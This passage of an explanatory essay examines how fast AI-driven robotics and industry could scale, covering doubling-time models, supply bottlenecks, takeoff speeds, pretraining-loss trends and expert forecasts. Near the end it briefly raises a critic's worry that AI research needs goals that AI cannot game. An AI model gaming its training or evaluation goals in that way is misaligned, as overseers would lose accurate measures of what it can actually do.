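Davidson and Hadshar collect estimates of how many doublings it takes to halve the cost. The estimates are 1 to 2.5 for hardware industries, 2 to 10 for energy, and about 3 for the economy as a whole. Computer chips are a famous exception, at 0.2. Davidson and Hadshar guess that robots will need 1 to 5.

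With a starting doubling time of one year and a twofold speed-up after every three doublings, growth would look like this:

| Doublings | Time for each | Years since the start | Size of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 year | 3 | 8 times |
| 4 to 6 | 6 months | 4.5 | 64 times |
| 7 to 9 | 3 months | 5.25 | 512 times |
| 10 to 12 | 6 weeks | 5.6 | 4,096 times |
| All later ones | Less and less | Never reaches 6 | No limit |

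The total time is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + ..., which approaches but never exceeds six years, however many doublings there are. The limit would be two years if the speed-up came after every doubling, and ten years if it came after every five. Since nothing physical can grow without limit, the pattern has to break before then.

Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to be the final limit. If robots were as efficient as human bodies, which use about 100 watts, then 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 100 trillion of them. Reaching that number would take roughly 30 doublings from the number of humanoids that existed when they wrote. On the central assumption, the doubling time would by then have fallen to a few hours. They find some support for short doubling times in biology, where fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

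Limits would probably appear much sooner. Unlike fruit flies, a growing industrial system has to make chips and steel, and it can't for long outpace its slowest essential part. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge this problem. Energy is a likely candidate for the slowest part, since its costs tend to fall more slowly than those of hardware. Today's solar panels take very roughly a year to generate the energy used to make them, so an economy powered only by them would find it hard to double much faster than that. Better panels or other energy sources would help, but energy technology would then have to improve as quickly as robots do.

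### A calculation for the whole economy

Manufacturing can't keep doubling by itself because it needs mines, power plants and builders. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) therefore uses official US data on what 398 industries buy from one another and how much equipment each needs. It assumes that robots and AI have replaced every worker and that technology doesn't otherwise improve.

The calculation looks for the fastest growth at which no industry runs short of anything. For each product:

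*output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out equipment + growth rate × equipment needed*

Take an imaginary economy with one product. Each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of equipment, which leaves 40 cents for expansion. If a dollar of yearly output requires 80 cents' worth of equipment, the economy can grow at a rate of 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5 a year, and doubles in about 1.4 years. Binder solves the same problem for all the industries together. The table converts the resulting growth rates into doubling times, with each row adding an assumption to the one above:

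| Assumption added | Factories run as they do now | Day and night, with normal downtime | Without ever stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor costs nothing | 1.1 years | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing have to be built | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining gets more expensive and clean power replaces fossil fuels | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction and delivery take time | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

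The cost of robots has surprisingly little effect on how fast the economy could grow. Binder assumes $30,000 per robot, but even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, factories running day and night could double the economy in a year and a half (ignoring the later rows). The slow part is expanding everything else, especially buildings, machinery and metal production.

These results agree well with Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of one year, but the two aren't really independent. Binder was one of the people who suggested their first method, and both calculations assume that machines can do all the work.

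Most economists would object to that assumption. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Jones and Tonetti argue that the explosion would be limited by "weak links", tasks that hold back everything else because nothing can substitute for them, however cheap the other tasks become. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers could move from the other 19 to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of labor.

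The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on how much work is left over. If the manual third of industrial labor were left, the limit would be only about threefold. People would also need time to retrain and move to where the work was.

Even with full automation, the economy couldn't immediately start doubling every year, because it would first have to change what it produces. Machinery is about 1% of US output today and would be 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the fastest way to make this shift without lowering anyone's consumption. Machinery and metal production double within months. Electricity and other utilities take the longest to double, at 4.3 years if plants run as they do now. Running everything day and night cuts this to 2.4 years, but allowing for construction time raises it again to about four. The next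 doubling takes roughly half as long.

Four years is a long time in AI, but that figure applies to the whole economy. AI companies could outbid other customers for the extra power long before the total doubled.

### How fast robot production could grow

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, starts from factories and parts instead of economic tables. It assumes that ordinary people run the expansion and leaves out the possibility that robots will help build more robots.

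Their figures for 2025 show how much growth depends on the type of robot:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | About 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |

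Humanoid production has kept up its pace in 2026, though counts differ. The research firm Omdia counted a little over 13,000 humanoids for 2025, as cited by Fortune (2026). For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000, while TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100. Their full-year projections are more than 50,000 and 60,000, respectively. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites a later Counterpoint figure of more than 38,000 by September. Depending on which counts are right, production is doubling every five to seven months.

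Most of these robots aren't contributing to a feedback loop. HumanoidMegaHub attributes most of the third-quarter growth to theme parks, shops and public venues. Denain and Rivière also warn that rapid growth is easier from a tiny base, and that many buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing.

Production in the Second World War gives some indication of how fast robot output might grow if robots suddenly became useful enough for nearly unlimited demand. Yearly growth in US fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold during the war. Synthetic rubber production grew even faster, but building the industry from almost nothing still took four years, even with government funding.

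A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant might take six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet of factory space and between 40,000 and 120,000 workers, which is not many for an industry of that size.

Most parts are plentiful, except for the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A typical humanoid in the study needs six reducers of one kind, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if all of them went into humanoids. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers. But the parts don't have to be as precise as computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think production could grow 10- to 30-fold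 by 2030 if demand were high enough.

If demand took off at the end of 2027, when humanoid robot production might be around 200,000 a year, they think 1.5 to 3 million a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, which implies that production doubles every 9 to 12 months. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, which implies doubling every 6 to 8 months, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well.

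So human-run factories might double humanoid production in a year or less, without any feedback loop. Robot makers could grow this fast because they would draw on a huge existing supply of steel, motors, batteries and electricity. A million humanoids, for example, would use less than 0.1% of the cameras made each year. Epoch AI's study doesn't test Davidson and Hadshar's estimate, which is for the doubling time of the whole industrial system. That doubling time becomes important only once robots have used up the spare supply.

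The writer Benjamin Todd reaches a much higher number in *How quickly could robots scale up?* Car makers produce about 90 million vehicles a year, each weighing around 1,500 kilograms. If robots weigh 80 kilograms and half of this capacity by weight can be converted, the same plants could reach roughly a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. Without converting car plants, robot makers would need 17 years to go from 10,000 robots a year to a billion, even if they doubled production every year.

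Floor space is probably a better measure than weight for estimating how many robots converted car plants could produce. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory would produce about 0.09 robots a year per square foot, nearly the same as the 0.1 vehicles a car factory produces. At that rate, converting every car plant in the world would yield around 80 million robots a year, less than a tenth of Todd's figure. That many robots would need about 160 times the present supply of reducers. Todd presents the weight-based calculation as an order-of-magnitude estimate and asks people who know manufacturing to correct it.

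### Suppliers and repairs

One reader, replying to Todd, objects that the factory is rarely the bottleneck. Car plants are surrounded by companies that make pumps, seats and motors, and those companies have their own suppliers, so a shortage anywhere in this network can stop production. The reader thinks robots resemble surgical machines more than cars, since each has many precise joints to calibrate, and expects the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years.

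Epoch AI's parts list suggests this objection is too pessimistic for simple humanoids. Chinese companies already make thousands a year, in clusters where suppliers and assemblers are close together. The objection is stronger for robots with human-like hands, which would need many more small, precise parts than anyone now makes.

Repairs could be expensive too. In the discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up?*, a reader points out that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, and would probably need two new engines and three new transmissions. The reader suggests that a robot used this heavily might need repairs worth 220% of its price. That would raise the cost of Todd's $10,000 robot, assuming it lasts three years, from about 40 cents an hour to $1.20, still far below any wage in a rich country. Todd replies that robot repair shops would become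 as common as car repair shops.

The main problem with repairs is therefore labor rather than money. If people have to do the repairs, more robots require more technicians, and repair work is among the hardest kinds of work to automate.

### Mines and interest rates

Critics of fast doubling times often bring up mining. Even with well-established methods, a new mine typically takes more than a decade to get from exploration to a feasible plan. Planning and permits then take 1.8 years, and construction another 2.6. Mines also have to be built where the ore is, unlike robot factories, which can go almost anywhere.

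Forethought's side replies that slow construction doesn't have to slow growth. If mines take three years to build and everything else doubles every year, builders can start eight times as much mining capacity in each three-year cycle as in the one before. Mines need less capital than the rest of manufacturing, so the economy could supply enough for this. In a discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, the same side argues that raw materials have never been a bottleneck for growth, and that sceptics need to explain why they would become one now.

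The first reply works for three years but not for the whole process. Over 14 years of yearly doubling, demand would grow about 16,000-fold, and nobody can plan a mine for that. Early growth would have to come from known deposits and expanding existing mines. The historical examples are of economies that grew by a few percent a year and so had decades to find new deposits or substitutes. Growth of 100% a year wouldn't allow that much time, although AI could presumably do much of the surveying and paperwork faster.

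Binder's calculations suggest that metals would slow growth only slightly, although mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc might take two to three times as much capital after several doublings of the economy. Oil is a bigger problem, because building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil. Replacing oil with solar power and batteries raises the economy's doubling time from about 11 months to a year and a half. That estimate includes only four hours of battery storage, and Binder agreed with a reader that this is far too little. All of these figures measure the cost of getting resources, so they don't fully answer an objection about delays.

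The second financial objection is that interest rates would rise sharply. If investors can double their money every year by building robot factories, they will want a similar return from everything else. A mine that takes 15 years to open would have to return about $33,000 for every dollar invested at the start.

High interest rates wouldn't stop the growth, because rates would be high only if some investments were paying very well. They would steer money toward investments that pay off quickly. Davidson and Hadshar point out that companies could respond by building cheaper, shorter-lived equipment. Similarly, the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that today's production methods suit low interest rates and expensive workers, so manufacturers would change them if labor became nearly free.

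But high interest rates make the mining problem worse, because they discourage the slow projects that later growth would need. Prices of scarce metals would have to rise a lot before anyone started looking for new deposits. Governments might pay for exploration instead, or growth might slow until mines could supply enough metal.

Getting permission to build and deploy robots could also take time. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* notes that Waymo's self-driving technology works but will still need years to replace most taxis, partly because of factories and regulators. Binder expects competition to weaken such limits, since robot factories banned in one state or country would go up in a neighboring one. This is plausible for factories, which can move, but less so for power lines and mines.

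### Whether more factories would mean more AI

The economy could double without helping AI much, because AI needs particular chips. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that advanced chip production could be the main bottleneck because it is very complex and has long lead times. Binder doubts this, arguing that chips would be a small part of the capital that a fast-growing economy needs, and that chip makers could offset long lead times by expanding more. Binder admits not having studied the question in detail, and says that the data could hide a chip bottleneck inside a larger industry.

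Binder is probably right about industrial growth. The model uses an estimate that one server with eight AI chips could do the thinking for more than a hundred workers. That estimate could be off by a factor of a hundred or more in either direction, but if it is roughly correct, robots and factories could run on relatively few chips, including older designs that are easier to make.

AI research is different because developers can use almost any amount of computing power and prefer the best chips available. Suppose that steel, electricity and robots all doubled every year, while the supply of lithography machines for the most advanced chips doubled every three. After six years there would be 64 times as many robots but only four times as many lithography machines. Robots could narrow that gap by helping to make the machines, but this would take far more precision than driving piles for a solar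 farm.

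## How gradual or sudden progress would change the loop

Growth models of the loop mostly begin with AI that can already do all the thinking. How AI gets there also matters, because robots, recordings and factories take years to accumulate, and AI could start helping to build them up early or late.

Progress is gradual if AI research ability rises through intermediate levels and people have time to use each one before the next arrives. It is sudden if AI goes from giving researchers little help to doing nearly all their desk work, with no useful stage in between. Gradual progress can still be very fast, because speed depends on how long the whole change takes. If AI's research speed doubled every month, for example, it would reach 32 times its starting level in five months. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to Mount Everest, which rises continuously but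 is far too steep to ski down.

### Two ways to measure a takeoff

AI researchers use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from limited to transformative. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test for it in his 2018 post *Takeoff speeds*. As Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains, Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it ever doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the present rate. So even on this "slow" path, weaker AI would have changed the world a great deal before the most powerful systems arrived.

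Those who expect a sudden takeoff, such as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, think weaker systems could be much less useful than this. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

World output is an awkward measure for a question about robots, because it could grow gradually even after a sudden jump in research ability. If AI learned to do all desk work next month, output might still take years to double, since construction and manufacturing would limit growth. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues more broadly against relying on output, and a reader commenting on it suggests that share prices might react sooner.

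Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, measures ability more directly. It estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to do all of them. Davidson first estimates how much more "effective compute", meaning computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, developers would need to train the more capable AI. His model then projects how quickly effective compute would grow as companies spend more, chips and algorithms improve, and AI does more of the research.

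Suppose the more capable AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, developers get there in four years. If help from AI raises the growth to a hundredfold a year, they need only two.

In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gave these probabilities, assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100:

| Time from 20% to 100% | Cognitive tasks in the world economy | AI research and development |
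|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | About 10% | Not given |
| Under 1 year | About 25% | About 10% |
| Under 3 years | About 50% | About 30% |
| Under 10 years | About 80% | About 70% |

Davidson expects the world economy to cross the gap faster because AI will automate AI research earlier than the wider economy. By the time AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would already be doing more than 20% of AI research, which would speed up all later progress.

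AI companies may now be near the start of the right-hand column. Anthropic counted Claude as leading 26% of its research and development in August, though leading a task under supervision is a looser standard than automating it.

### A six-year example

The bottleneck formula shows how much the path of AI progress could matter for robotics. Suppose that 70% of a robotics project is desk work (*c* = 0.7) and that physical steps always take as long as they do now. On the gradual path, AI doubles the speed of desk work each year. On the sudden path, AI gives no help for five years, then makes desk work 64 times as fast in the sixth. The table shows how much progress robotics makes in each calendar year, measured in years of progress at the old pace.

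| Year | Gradual: desk-work speed | Gradual: progress | Sudden: desk-work speed | Sudden: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.6 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 16 | 2.9 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 32 | 3.1 | 64 | 3.2 |
| Total | | 13.2 | | 8.2 |

The sudden path ends with AI twice as fast, but with five fewer years of robotics progress. Most of the benefit comes from the early doublings. Raising AI speed from 1 to 4 more than doubles the pace of robotics, while raising it from 32 to 64 adds only about 3%, because by then physical steps take up nearly all the time. Christiano made the same point about the economy in general, arguing that a slower takeoff means AI has a larger effect sooner.

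The result depends heavily on when the jump comes. If AI reaches 64 at the start of the third year, the sudden path gains 14.9 years of progress and beats the gradual one. If the jump comes at the start of the fourth year, the sudden path gains 12.6 and falls just short. The two paths tie if the jump comes about two years and nine months in. So the example mainly shows the value of getting help early, which a sudden path can also provide.

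The result also depends on physical steps. If robotics were entirely desk work, the gradual path would gain 63 years of progress (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32) and the sudden path 69, even with the jump in the last year. One year of extremely fast AI can make up for five slow years only if nothing else slows progress, which is nearly true of mathematics but far from true of robotics.

### What builds up on the gradual path

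The example leaves out robots, data and test sites. Including them would probably widen the gap. On the gradual path, each improvement in AI makes some robots worth buying. Customers put them to work, the robots record what they do, and the money from sales pays for more robots.

In a hypothetical example, both paths start with 1,000 general-purpose robots doing varied paid work, each recording for 20 hours a day. On the gradual path, the number of robots doubles every year. On the sudden path, it grows by 20% a year because the robots improve slowly. By the start of the sixth year, the gradual path has 32,000 robots and about 26,000 years of recordings, while the sudden path has about 2,500 robots and 6,200 years of recordings. A very capable AI would then have about 13 times as many robots to work with and four times as much data to learn from on the gradual path as on the sudden one.

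These growth rates are made up, and the real difference could be smaller because humanoid production is already growing quickly without a researcher-level model. But many of those robots may not record much useful work.

Test sites also take time to develop. A warehouse that has used robots for three years has safety procedures, trained technicians and a record of what goes wrong. Some faults, such as the loose cable in Agility's humanoids, show up only after months of use. If progress were gradual, a company would find many of these faults before it had its best AI, and could give that AI the records.

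Manufacturers also need advance notice of demand, because the number of robots available in the sixth year depends partly on orders placed in the fourth and fifth. On the sudden path, few customers would have a reason to place those orders. Investors who expected the jump could still fund factories early, as they have with data centers, but they would be betting on robots that didn't work yet.

### Catching up after a jump

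The argument for a quick catch-up is that, after the jump, robotics gains 3.2 years of progress at the old pace every calendar year. The gap is five years of progress at the old pace, so the sudden path would reach the gradual path's six-year total about 19 months late, even if physical steps took as long as ever.

Overhangs could shorten the delay. Three are especially relevant:

- **Computing power.** Developers could move chips from other work to robotics within days and train much larger robot models.
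- **Existing robots.** If Isola is right that a cloud model could control almost any connected robot, the AI could start with machines that people had already built.
- **Human workers.** An AI could direct people to build prototypes and run tests, though *The Industrial Explosion* notes that regulation and workers' ability to adapt would affect how quickly this spread.

The same paper argues that companies could also convert existing factories to make robots. By the time they needed new buildings, robot technology would probably have improved enough to make those buildings cheaper.

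The sudden path would catch up by the end of the sixth year only if physical steps shrank from 30 days per project to about 11. A laboratory might cut them to 10 days by running three shifts instead of one, but extra shifts can't speed up deliveries or a wear test that already runs overnight. If they shorten only half of the physical time, it falls to 20 days and the sudden path's total rises from 8.2 to 9.7, which still leaves most of the gap.

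If AI improved gradually, people would use up much of each overhang along the way. They would connect robot arms to better models as soon as that became worthwhile and extend laboratory hours once desk work stopped being the slow part. After a sudden jump, more of these resources would be unused, so progress could be unusually fast in the years just after it. Once the resources ran out, further growth would depend on new robots and factories.

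Some overhangs are readier to use than others. Computing power is the easiest to redirect, but it doesn't supply the missing data. Many factory arms have no cameras and run on closed control software. Human workers can see, handle cables and reach awkward places, so they could make the most difference in the first year.

### Whether software alone could cause a jump

A jump could happen without new chips if AI rapidly improved its own algorithms. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), the key number is *r*:

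*r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs*

If *r* is above 1, doubling research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the algorithms. The same chips can then run more than twice as many AI researchers, so the next doubling comes sooner. If *r* is below 1, each round brings a smaller gain than the last, and progress slows until developers get more chips.

Estimates of *r* based on recent progress could be too high, because some algorithms help much more in large training runs and companies have been making their runs larger every year. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a method makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient but large runs four times as efficient. If computing power stayed fixed while AI improved the software, companies couldn't count on that extra gain. Davidson thinks the correction is probably small because companies seem to measure their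 progress every few months, and computing power doesn't grow much in that time.

A burst of software progress might also stop early. AI researchers could take months instead of years to find all the easy improvements that current chips allow, then have to wait for more chips. Robotics would get a limited boost, and robots and factories could catch up during the pause.

### What the pretraining data suggest

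The most striking recent evidence of a jump comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it for particular jobs. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, averaged over the text. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that gives every correct token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69.

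*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the 13 models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. A model that gave correct tokens a 50% chance would give them a 51% chance a year later at the old rate and 58% at the new one.

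Estimates of the ratio range from about 4 to 10 depending on how METR fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement error, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

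Even if the break is real, AI research ability may not have improved suddenly at the same time. According to Techkoll, two broad indexes of what models can do, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no break at that time. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as written reasoning, which affects the indexes but not the loss.

Language models have become more capable before with little change in loss. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the models improved enormously over those almost three years. Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. They had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after the stage that pretraining loss measures,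 as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

The break could also have an ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of human research at once and use the computing power that had built up in the meantime. If so, the break is a small example of an overhang, and the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up that overhang. The explanation fits the timing well, but gw presents it as the default hypothesis and doesn't claim to have proved it.

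### One step or continuing acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence that AI progress has sped up on three of four measures of ability. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, brought both a one-time jump and improvement two to three times as fast as before.

METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist began in 2024, suggests that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got about a year earlier, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models and its progress doubled in speed. Each company sped up once and then improved steadily, whereas a feedback loop driven by AI agents should keep increasing the pace.

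Mowshowitz (2026) disagrees in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. One can argue for a single step from public models alone, but Mowshowitz thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. The data are too sparse to settle this, and much of the unpublished evidence METR saw also had several plausible interpretations.

AI already saves robotics researchers time programming robots, tuning policies and improving simulators, and it has improved at all three over several model releases. Progress so far looks gradual and fast, with some jumps. It doesn't look like the sudden path in the six-year example, though a larger jump could still come later.

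### Uneven gains across research tasks

Gains are also uneven across the skills that research needs. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving quickly on tasks whose answers a computer could check, but lagged on tasks that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. OpenAI's agents also do better at some kinds of work than others.

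Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can quickly check the result, which often isn't possible with tests on real robots. Judgment about which test to run would therefore be especially valuable in robotics, and may be among the last skills AI acquires.

Unevenness makes overall progress more gradual, because AI takes over different parts of research at different times. But it also means that automating the last part has a large effect. A 100-day robotics project might include 70 days of desk work, 20 of which need judgment that AI doesn't yet have. If AI does the other 50 days of desk work 50 times faster, the project takes 51 days. If AI then learns to do the judgment work just as fast, the project takes 31.4 days. Adding that skill speeds up the project by about 60%, whereas doing the other desk work instantly would have saved only one more day.

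### Observations that would tell the paths apart

| What to watch | Continued gradual progress | Signs of a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Falls steadily, or more slowly once delayed research is used up | Falls faster with each new model |
| Capability indexes | Stay close to their current trends | Turn upward at several companies within months |
| Algorithms tested with last year's computing power | Similar or shrinking gains | Growing gains as AI does more of the research |
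| Research judgment | Improves over several releases | Goes from poor to expert in one or two |
| Robotics laboratories | Finish projects faster each year | Keep their old pace until AI takes over most desk work |

The test with last year's computing power would be the most informative about software. Davidson asks companies to train a small model with their newest algorithms and work out how much computing power the old algorithms would have needed to match it. In one of his invented examples, the newest algorithms look 3 times as efficient by the usual method but only 2.5 times as efficient with computing power held fixed. Companies could publish the ratio without revealing the algorithms.

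In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says he would pay most attention to two public measures, Anthropic's capability index and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete. Both give a lot of weight to coding and long autonomous tasks, the abilities Todd considers most important for starting a feedback loop. A model that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks might soon be able to do so over several months, so the time horizon could rise sharply without a separate breakthrough.

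Robotics laboratories could provide their own evidence by recording how much time each project spends on desk work and how much it spends waiting for robots, parts and tests. If the share of time spent on desk work falls year by year, AI is helping gradually. Christiano's measure would show the change later, because world output would change only after factories and customers had responded.

Access to models complicates all of these signs. If an AI company improves its models steadily but keeps the best ones to itself for two years, its own researchers see gradual progress, while researchers at a robotics laboratory elsewhere see a sudden jump when the models are released. The laboratory will have had no chance to buy the robots or collect the recordings that the new models could use.

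## What forecasters and researchers expect

Many forecasts give a date for AI that matches human researchers, but far fewer estimate how long capable robots would take to follow. The largest survey of AI researchers covered both research and physical work, though it dates from 2023.

### How AI researchers ranked physical and mental work

AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers that autumn. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Each researcher estimated when four of 39 tasks would become feasible. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. The table shows when each task reached a 50% chance of being feasible in the combined answers.

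| Task | Years from 2023 | Rough date |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 10 or fewer | By 2033 |
| Wire a new house | 17 | 2040 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | 19 | 2042 |
| Prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals | 22 | 2045 |
| Solve long-standing open problems in mathematics | 27 | 2050 |

So the researchers expected a robot electrician slightly before an AI that could write good research papers, and ten years before an AI that could solve famous mathematical problems. In the next survey, in December 2024, the forecast for solving such a problem was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Less than two years later, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Meanwhile, Rivière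 and Denain's February review found no robot that had attempted to connect the cables inside a PC.

Anyone who had used the survey to estimate the lag between mental and physical work would have got its direction wrong.

### Why tasks and occupations got such different dates

The survey also asked one group when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. The group's combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Another group answered a similar question about every *occupation*, and its forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Earlier surveys had the same gap. In the first, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), respondents predicted that full automation of labor was 122 years away.

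It is tempting to read the 69 years as the time robots would need to catch up with thinking machines. Grace and colleagues mention something like this as one possibility, since people may picture physical work when they think about jobs but not when they think about tasks. But they say they don't know the cause, and the two sets of questions differed in other ways:

- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
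- People who got the question about occupations first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought more obstacles to mind.
- Some people may have answered when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions asked only about feasibility.

Respondents also named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common categories were computing and mathematics (91 answers), science (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts and media (39). These answers are evidence against the physical explanation, because if slow robots had been the main worry, we would expect construction or repair near the top.

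Even the format of a question had a large effect. Some people gave the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and others gave the chance for particular years. For the question about tasks, the first format implied a wait of 17 years and the second a wait of 34. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the questions about tasks and occupations, and finds that the median expert gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That 55-year range shows how unsure people were better than the single year 2047 or 2116 does.

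### Forecasts in which robots follow quickly

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has a much shorter lag. In it, AI takes over AI research in 2027, and robot production expands rapidly in 2028, with superhuman AI designing the robots. About a year is just long enough to convert existing car plants but leaves little time for suppliers to make enough gearboxes.

Todd finds that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event the scenario placed at the start of 2028 would happen between spring 2028 and spring 2029. But Todd's figure is for AI progress overall, and robot factories could fall further behind. The scenario also described the path its authors thought most likely, in which events came earlier than in their median forecast.

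Daniel Kokotajlo gave updated dates in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). In November, Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, but said it could take until 2028 or 2029. Kokotajlo also expects current weaknesses, such as the need for huge amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly once AI does the research.

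If an AI could learn to use an unfamiliar robot arm in a few hours, as people do, the 100,000-year data gap would hardly matter. The robot models that reportedly learn a task from one demonstration had extensive training beforehand, and nobody has yet shown that better research can remove the need for that training.

Patel started out more skeptical but reached similar dates. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel was impressed by how quickly AI had progressed in mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer, and thinks AI research has enough measurable goals for similarly fast progress.

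One critic objected that somebody first has to define a goal that AI can't game. Patel replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that pretraining loss is one such goal, and that the speed at which a model masters an unfamiliar video game could be another. These measures are useful because a computer can calculate them quickly, whereas measuring success at plugging in cables takes a real robot and many trials.

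Patel's reply about data also applies better to language models than to robots. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better model designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text more carefully and generating synthetic text, which AI researchers can do on a computer. A robotics team can filter recordings too, but someone has to make them first, and synthetic recordings from a simulator reproduce its errors in modeling physical contact.

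Forethought's stages of industrial growth also put physical automation after cognitive automation, but without dates or a stated lag.

### Erdil's longer timeline

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has consistently expected a longer wait. In 2025, Erdil's median estimate was that AI would be able to do all remote work in about 20 years. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives an estimate of 30 to 35 years or more until AI drives much faster economic growth.

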